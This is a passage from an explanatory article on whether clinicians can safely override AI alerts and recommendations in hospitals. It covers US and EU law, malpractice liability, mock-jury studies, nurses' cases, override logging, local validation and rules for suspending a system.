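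Another new law, SB 503, fills part of the gap. From January 2027, developers must give hospitals documentation on training data, performance and foreseeable risks, according to Holland & Knight. But physicians will see it only if the hospital passes it on. The law also focuses on bias against groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex or age, and a patient with a rare drug reaction may not belong to any such group.

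### Blaming the clinician who didn't override

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's mistake and the harm, so the defendant is no longer liable. Suppose an AI product misses a brain bleed and the physician accepts its answer. The manufacturer could argue that it is not liable because the physician should have caught the mistake.

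The bill would have prevented companies that develop such systems, and hospitals that select or deploy them, from using this defence. They could still have argued that the physician was partly at fault. A jury could have found the manufacturer 60% to blame and the physician 40%, for example, but the manufacturer would still have been responsible for its share.

National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union, said this would stop companies from scapegoating health workers. California already prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but a company can still try to put all the blame on the person who trusted the AI.

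The physician's veto allows the manufacturer to raise this defence but doesn't make it a strong one. Courts generally treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and physicians' failure to catch AI errors is easy to foresee. If a manufacturer claimed to have relied on physicians to catch its mistakes, a patient's lawyer could cite the experiments with planted errors.

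The governor's view of this part of the bill is not publicly known. Nonalgorithmic notes that his veto message did not discuss it. Holland & Knight says he praised the bill's goals and urged lawmakers to return to the subject.

Clinicians in California may get some help from SB 947, a general employment law that takes effect in July 2027. It prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of software output alone. If a hospital used software to score its physicians on how often they overrode AI, it would need other evidence before disciplining or dismissing a physician for a low score. The law would not stop a manager who disliked an override from punishing the physician without using software.

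### The federal Right to Override Act

U.S. Senator Edward Markey's 2025 bill, the *Right to Override Act*, is the most direct attempt to protect overriding. It defines an override as a decision contrary to an AI system's output. Employers would have to let health professionals override when they judge it appropriate, and in time to help the patient. The rule would also cover people who decide for insurers whether to pay for treatment.

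Here is how it compares with the two California bills:

| | AB 1979 | AB 2575 | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Vetoed | Federal bill |
| Judgement | Reasonable steps to preserve it | Declared state policy | AI may not replace it |
| Right to override | Implied | Implied | Explicit |
| Protection from retaliation | None stated | If the override or reliance was the only reason | If the employer acted because of the override |

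The federal bill's protection against retaliation is much stronger than AB 2575's. It covers worse shifts, bad performance reviews and the loss of admitting privileges as well as dismissal. For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the burden of proof from a law that protects whistleblowers in aviation. Under that standard, the employee must show only that the protected act contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The nurse who had also been late twice would have a reasonable chance under this rule.

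Professionals could also sue their employers, and the Department of Labor could impose penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one. Unlike AB 2575, the bill protects professionals who override an AI system but not those who follow its bad advice in good faith.

The U.S. Senate bill's rules on data are debatable. Employers could not share data that revealed how often a particular professional, or an identifiable group, overrode the software, except with patients or in legal proceedings. This would prevent a hospital from circulating a ranking of doctors by how often they override. But a hospital also needs to study individual overrides to learn which were right, and a broad reading of "sharing" could make that difficult. The bill would still let hospitals review how well the AI itself performs.

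If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US device law uses the clinician's ability to check software in a different way, to decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

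- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

The last condition matters most for overrides. A program that recommends a drug may meet it by showing the guideline and test results behind its choice, but should fail if the recommendation comes from a calculation nobody can follow. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and how well it performed in validation.

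The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. The agency had treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

This change could make edge cases harder to spot. For most patients there may be only one reasonable option, and listing alternatives would waste the physician's time. But the number of reasonable options depends on the patient. If a system misclassifies an unusual patient as ordinary, it will recommend the ordinary treatment, and a physician who sees no alternatives has less to prompt her to doubt it.

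A clinician who is able to review a recommendation may still be too busy to read the explanation, and the trials offer little evidence that explanations help physicians notice errors. When software qualifies for the exemption, no regulator checks its accuracy before it reaches patients, so the physician's review partly replaces the FDA's.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

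The article names automation bias and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of it. This improves on laws that assume the clinician will notice a mistake, but it is still optimistic, given that planted errors misled even trained physicians. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not require a person to review every output before it takes effect. The prostate-scan system described by Shojaei and colleagues, which would rule out cancer in some patients without a radiologist, could in principle comply with the article, but the hospital would need people who could send any patient to a radiologist and switch off automatic decisions when something went wrong.

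Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. This includes most software that helps diagnose patients. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for these products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the rules for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

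The rules for medical devices may change more fundamentally. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a different part of the Act, so that most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add similar requirements to device law. Manufacturers complain that they face two overlapping sets of rules, and one set would be simpler. But device law lacks the Act's detailed list of what a human overseer must be able to do, so patients would lose that protection unless the Commission added it.

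None of this protects a physician whose employer punishes her for overriding the system. The article requires that she be able to stop it, but any protection for her job has to come from employment law.

### Liability for following or rejecting AI

In most countries, and in every US state, a patient who sues a physician for malpractice must show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The Medical Board of California defines the standard as the skill and care that other reasonably careful physicians would ordinarily use in the same or similar circumstances. This definition does not depend on whether the physician agreed with a computer.

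A physician can therefore be liable for following wrong advice that a careful colleague would have rejected, or for rejecting correct advice that a careful colleague would have accepted. A bad outcome alone isn't enough to show negligence, because she may have examined the patient, considered the recommendation and made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong.

This standard is difficult to apply to edge cases. If only a few physicians have ever seen a similar patient, there may be no ordinary practice to compare the physician's care with. The Bactrim patient's physicians, for example, would have had little chance of finding out how most of their colleagues handle lung failure after an acne prescription. Expert witnesses would have to reason from what a careful physician should have noticed, and they might well disagree.

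The software could also change the standard of care. If nearly every hospital used a reliable system to detect brain bleeds, a physician who ignored it without a good reason would look careless. That would be fair for ordinary patients. But if the patient was unusual, a court could penalize the physician for the independent thinking that the override is supposed to protect, unless it asked whether the system worked well for similar patients.

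Lawsuits also overrepresent the overrides that turn out badly. Suppose a physician examines 100 patients with sepsis alerts and dismisses every alert, and three of the patients turn out to have sepsis. The other 97 avoided needless antibiotics and have no reason to sue, so a jury would only see a case from one of the three. A physician who treats all 100 will probably never face a jury, even if some patients suffer side effects. Fear of liability could therefore push physicians to follow alerts they have good reason to dismiss.

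### What mock juries decided

In a study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react by giving members of the public hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality and the patient had sued. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

This is understandable, because the AI's finding shows that the problem was detectable. The patient's lawyer can also tell a simple story in which the computer warned the doctor and she ignored it.

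Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist if they learned how often the AI's positive findings were false. For example, a juror may think a physician was reckless to dismiss an alert from the old Epic sepsis model until learning that most of the model's alerts at Michigan were false.

However, an average error rate can mislead jurors about an edge case. Suppose a system's findings are false 5% of the time overall, but half the time in patients with an unusual lung disease. A physician who dismissed a finding in one of those patients might have had a good reason. If the jury hears only the 5%, the figure will count against her. She would need data on how the system performs in patients like hers, and those data often don't exist.

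A second study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had breached her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

Judging first might not have made the radiologist more accurate, since it brought no overall gain in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital that introduced a second reading to satisfy juries could use a lot of radiologists' time without preventing many errors. But recording a radiologist's judgment before she sees the AI's output would at least give a court better evidence than her memory.

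Axios covered this research on 23 November 2026 under the headline *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The headline is fair for the disagreements the studies tested, in which the AI was right, the radiologist was wrong and the patient came to harm. The studies didn't test how a jury would treat a physician who followed bad AI advice about an unusual patient, or measure how many physicians would be sued for a sensible override.

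Real trials also differ from hypothetical ones in that both sides call experts and the jurors discuss the case with each other, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. I trust the direction of these results, that a correct AI finding makes a physician's miss look worse, much more than the exact percentages.

### The AMA's call for protection

In November 2026, the AMA called for liability protection for physicians. Its concern is understandable, since a physician may have had no say in which system her hospital bought, no access to its training data, and only a few seconds to decide whether to trust its output.

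A rule that protected physicians whenever they followed AI would reward deference. A physician who suspected that the system's prediction was wrong for an unusual patient would then have to choose between the legally safe answer and the one she thought was right. Protecting only overrides would instead encourage her to reject good advice about ordinary patients.

Protecting any reasonable decision, whether to follow the system or override it, avoids both incentives. In principle, the standard of care already does nearly this. In practice, it is hard to prove afterwards that the decision was reasonable, and a physician would be better able to do so if she had the system's error rates and limitations before any lawsuit.

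If the law excused the physician but the manufacturer could still argue that her failure to override was a superseding cause, an injured patient might have nobody to sue for compensation. A protection for physicians would therefore work better alongside something like the liability clause in AB 2575, which kept the companies and hospitals that choose these systems liable for their share of the harm.

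## What does a working override need in a hospital?

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on a leukaemia patient at UC Davis Medical Center who had set off a sepsis alert. His nurse, Melissa Beebe, was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm hadn't taken his leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises the article, she said she needed a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol and could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

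UC Davis described its rules differently. It told the newspaper that it recommends the blood test but does not require it, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use her judgement and contact the physician. It also said it disciplines nobody for overriding an algorithm unless the decision is "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts could be honest. A nurse may have a formal right to refuse and still not use it, because she hasn't heard of it, doesn't trust it, or can't reach the physician in time.

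The negative test doesn't prove that the protocol was bad. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, so a missed infection can kill such a patient quickly, and an unnecessary blood test may be justified to avoid that. The case is better evidence about how authority was assigned, because the physician had the final say when the nurse was the one with a reason to doubt the alert.

### Knowing what is behind an alert

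An AI alert may look like an ordinary order by the time it reaches the bedside. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

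Hart knew the instruction came from an alert, so he had reason to suspect that nobody had considered the patient's kidneys. If he had thought it was a physician's decision about this patient, he might have been slower to object.

A clinician also needs to know which patients the developers tested the system on. AMIA wants AI tools to carry something like a drug label, with indications and contraindications. A label that stated how many leukaemia patients were in the tests would have given Beebe and the physician something to discuss. For many products, such a label would contain little information. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those FDA-cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three had studies that measured outcomes such as death or readmission, and studies often excluded vulnerable patients.

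Clinicians may not want the information developers like to provide. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output. For Hart's patient, "check for kidney failure before giving fluids" would have been more useful than an AUROC.

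Staff also need to see the evidence behind each alert. Beebe told the Journal, "I can't know why. I just have to do it." Staff who aren't given a reason may invent one. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes research by Madeleine Elish on another sepsis system. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the record for keywords, and a doctor advised colleagues to trust it, saying it was probably smarter than clinicians. The project's leaders changed their training and documentation after hearing from nurses.

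Evans (2026) notes that a satisfying explanation can also make people trust an inaccurate prediction. It is therefore safer to display the measurements that raised the score and when each was taken. For example, if an abnormal white-cell count had contributed to the alert at UC Davis, Beebe could have pointed out that leukaemia itself changes the count.

### Time and authority at the bedside

Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

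A sepsis alert that was right half the time would be doing well. With the newer Epic model, staff at four health systems would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. At five minutes per check, that is about 1.75 to 3 hours of work per case. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a viewpoint in The Lancet, which argues that under such pressure oversight often collapses into cursory approval. The viewpoint is an opinion piece, but its claim is plausible given this workload.

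The legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes that hospitals give clinicians clear, limited roles in overseeing AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). When a sepsis alert goes off, a hospital might ask the nurse only whether anything about the patient makes the standard treatment unsafe. She could answer that in a minute, and it is the question that mattered for Hart's patient.

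The nurse also needs authority to act on her answer. National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the system, 31% said they weren't, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and the last two groups total only about 160 people. Still, if a nurse has to ask permission, her override depends on whether someone is free to answer.

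*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a similar story about scheduling. "Susan", a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones, spends a week looking for somebody with the power to override the software that assigns her shifts, and finds nobody. Later she checks AI-generated orders and chart summaries for errors. The report draws on focus groups and argues openly against the way AI firms are bringing their products into hospitals, so it is better evidence that such problems occur than of how often they do.

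The accounts also overlap. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors, citing National Nurses United and Scientific American. Beebe, a union representative, appears in both the Journal's article and Scientific American's. The accounts come from a few well-connected sources, and nurses who are content with their hospital's software have less reason to talk to a reporter.

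A sensible override would let a nurse pause one step of a protocol, such as the fluids, while a named physician comes to look. Hart got this only because a physician happened to be within earshot. The pause has to be short, because many alerts are right. The AMA reports that in a study at Johns Hopkins of TREWS, a sepsis system, patients with sepsis whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the other sepsis patients with alerts. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed the clearest cases fastest.

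### Working without the system

A clinician who rejects an output, or a hospital that turns the software off, needs another way to reach a decision. A hospital may have to turn software off after a recall. A study summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

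UC Davis handled this well with BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses found its alerts vague and got few clear answers from managers when they asked how it would work on different body types. The hospital had kept its existing monitors running alongside the device, so when it decided after about a year that the new alerts offered no clear advantage, it could drop BioButton without leaving anyone unmonitored.

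Older scoring tools such as the Modified Early Warning Score could serve as a fallback for AI alerts because they award points by fixed rules that experts set. These tools may also fail on unusual patients, and staff have to stay in practice. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

### Recording a disagreement

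*Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post Launch Control* recommends that hospitals log overrides, look for patterns in them, and name an owner for each tool who follows up on concerns. Many hospitals apparently don't do this. In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging Behind Deployment Velocity* (2026), 84% of surveyed providers said they don't capture overrides consistently. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a press release for a report that offers a remedy for the problem.

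The override form has to be quick, or busy staff will click whatever makes it disappear. But a single "dismiss" button wouldn't record why they disagreed. The alert may well have been right that Hart's patient had sepsis, but he objected to the fluids, the usual treatment, which were dangerous for her. The form could offer four or five reasons, such as "alert wrong", "treatment unsafe for this patient" and "already being treated", with room for a few words. It should also let staff report cases where there was no alert, like that of the Bactrim patient.

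Software can also use a nurse's doubts directly. A Columbia University team built a model called Concern, which tracks how often nurses check on a patient and whether they write notes such as "seems off". Early results suggest it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods. This could help a patient whose test results fit no familiar pattern but whose nurse is worried. The model could also fail on a short-staffed ward, where nurses check less often because they have no time.

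None of this works if clinicians fear the consequences of disagreeing with the AI. Clinicians told the Journal that colleagues who are penalised for overriding AI will rely on it more. Legal protection is patchy, so much depends on the hospital's own policy and whether staff believe it. A hospital must still be able to discipline someone for a reckless decision, but it can judge the care itself, as UC Davis says it does, and keep individual override counts out of performance reviews.

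### Too few cases for one clinician, or one hospital

Even a clinician with all of this will see too few rare patients to know whether the system fails on them. Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year. If they resemble the general population, about ten will have a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000. If 7% of those ten develop sepsis, the rate at Michigan, the hospital will see fewer than one case of sepsis a year among them. It would take about 200 years to collect the 139 cases needed to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points.

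Two hundred hospitals of that size could collect the cases in about a year. They would need to record the software version, score and alert threshold for each case, since hospitals configure the same product very differently. There is little infrastructure for this. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report that found no agreed definitions or central system for reporting AI incidents. A policy roadmap from the Australian alliance AAAiH (2026) calls for immediate funding to detect new risks in AI already in use and tell others about them. *Incident 1374* in the public AI Incident Database describes the dialysis case and may alert other hospitals to the danger, but a single entry can't show how common such cases are.

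One hospital can still learn a lot about broader groups. If 2% of its patients were on dialysis and 7% of those developed sepsis, it would see 28 cases a year and reach its 139 in five years. That is slow, but a serious problem would show sooner. Many hospitals could also track pregnant patients and those with blood cancer or organ transplants.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital first test a model on its own past records. The hospital would then run the model in silent mode, making predictions about current patients that staff compare with what happened before anyone uses the predictions for care. It would adjust the model based on the results, start using it, and repeat the tests over time.

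An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania shows why repeated checks matter. It prompts oncologists to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who are likely to die soon. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

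Few hospitals seem equipped for such work. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had bought AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for testing. For some, "validation" meant checking that the tool suited the workflow. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review which found that silent trials also vary widely and that some measured things of no clinical use.

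Clinicians often stop overseeing an AI system once it is running. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for them to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil names neither the review nor its researchers, which makes the claim hard to check. His headline also overstates the finding, because a hospital may have had oversight that the study didn't mention. Even so, if all 12 research teams left it out, they probably didn't consider it an important part of the deployment.

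### What an override rate means

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes override rates among the things a hospital should monitor. The rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether staff dismissed the right alerts. Suppose two wards each get 100 sepsis alerts, of which 12 are right, as with the old Epic model at Michigan. Both wards dismiss 80, so both have an override rate of 80%. On one ward, all 80 were false alarms, so the staff did an excellent job. On the other, the 80 included ten of the patients with sepsis, about as many as if the staff had dismissed alerts at random.

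A low override rate is no easier to interpret. It could mean that the system is accurate, that staff have stopped thinking about its answers, or that they are afraid to disagree. Beebe's case would have lowered the rate at UC Davis, because she did what the alert required.

A hospital has to review a sample of accepted outputs as well as overrides, ideally with reviewers who don't know what the AI recommended. It also needs to review a sample of patients who had no alert. At Michigan, about two-thirds of the sepsis cases had no alert, so they wouldn't appear among the accepted outputs or the overrides.

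A hospital needs to review overrides before retraining the model on them, because some overrides are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the physician was right in only about 30% of her disagreements with the AI. If she had overridden it every time, about 70% of the new labels would have been wrong, and the retrained model would have learned her mistakes.

Recorded outcomes can also mislead, because they depend on what staff did. If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and nobody tests the patient, the record may never show sepsis, and the override will look correct. If a physician accepts an alert and gives antibiotics early, the patient may recover before meeting the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look false. According to Gauci, the US standards institute warns that reliable answers are often unavailable for systems in use and that user feedback tends to be biased.

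### When to switch a system off

A hospital should decide in advance who can suspend a system and on what evidence. Without a rule, staff may spend weeks arguing while the system keeps making the same mistake. Hospitals have no settled standard to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists as an open research question which measurements should trigger action.

A statistical rule for suspending a system can work for common failures. Suppose a fifth of the system's alerts are normally right, and the hospital suspends it if 10 or fewer of 100 alerts in a month are right. A system working normally would be suspended by chance in fewer than 1% of months. But if leukaemia patients account for only five alerts a month, all five would be wrong by chance about one month in three. A rule that protected these patients by suspending the system whenever all five were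 wrong would suspend a normally working system about four months a year.

For small groups, one serious event with a plausible explanation should be enough to start a review. Hart's objection met that standard, since anyone with medical training can see why a routine dose of fluid is dangerous for a patient whose kidneys have failed.

Suspending a whole system can also harm patients. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% after UC San Diego introduced an AI alert in two emergency departments. The researchers compared 705 days before the change with 145 days after it, so the season, the pandemic or other changes in care could explain some of the improvement. If the alert caused part of it, turning the system off because of a few unusual patients could cause more deaths than it prevented. The hospital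 can often make a smaller change. In the dialysis case, it could have kept the alert and removed automatic fluids from the protocol for patients with kidney failure.
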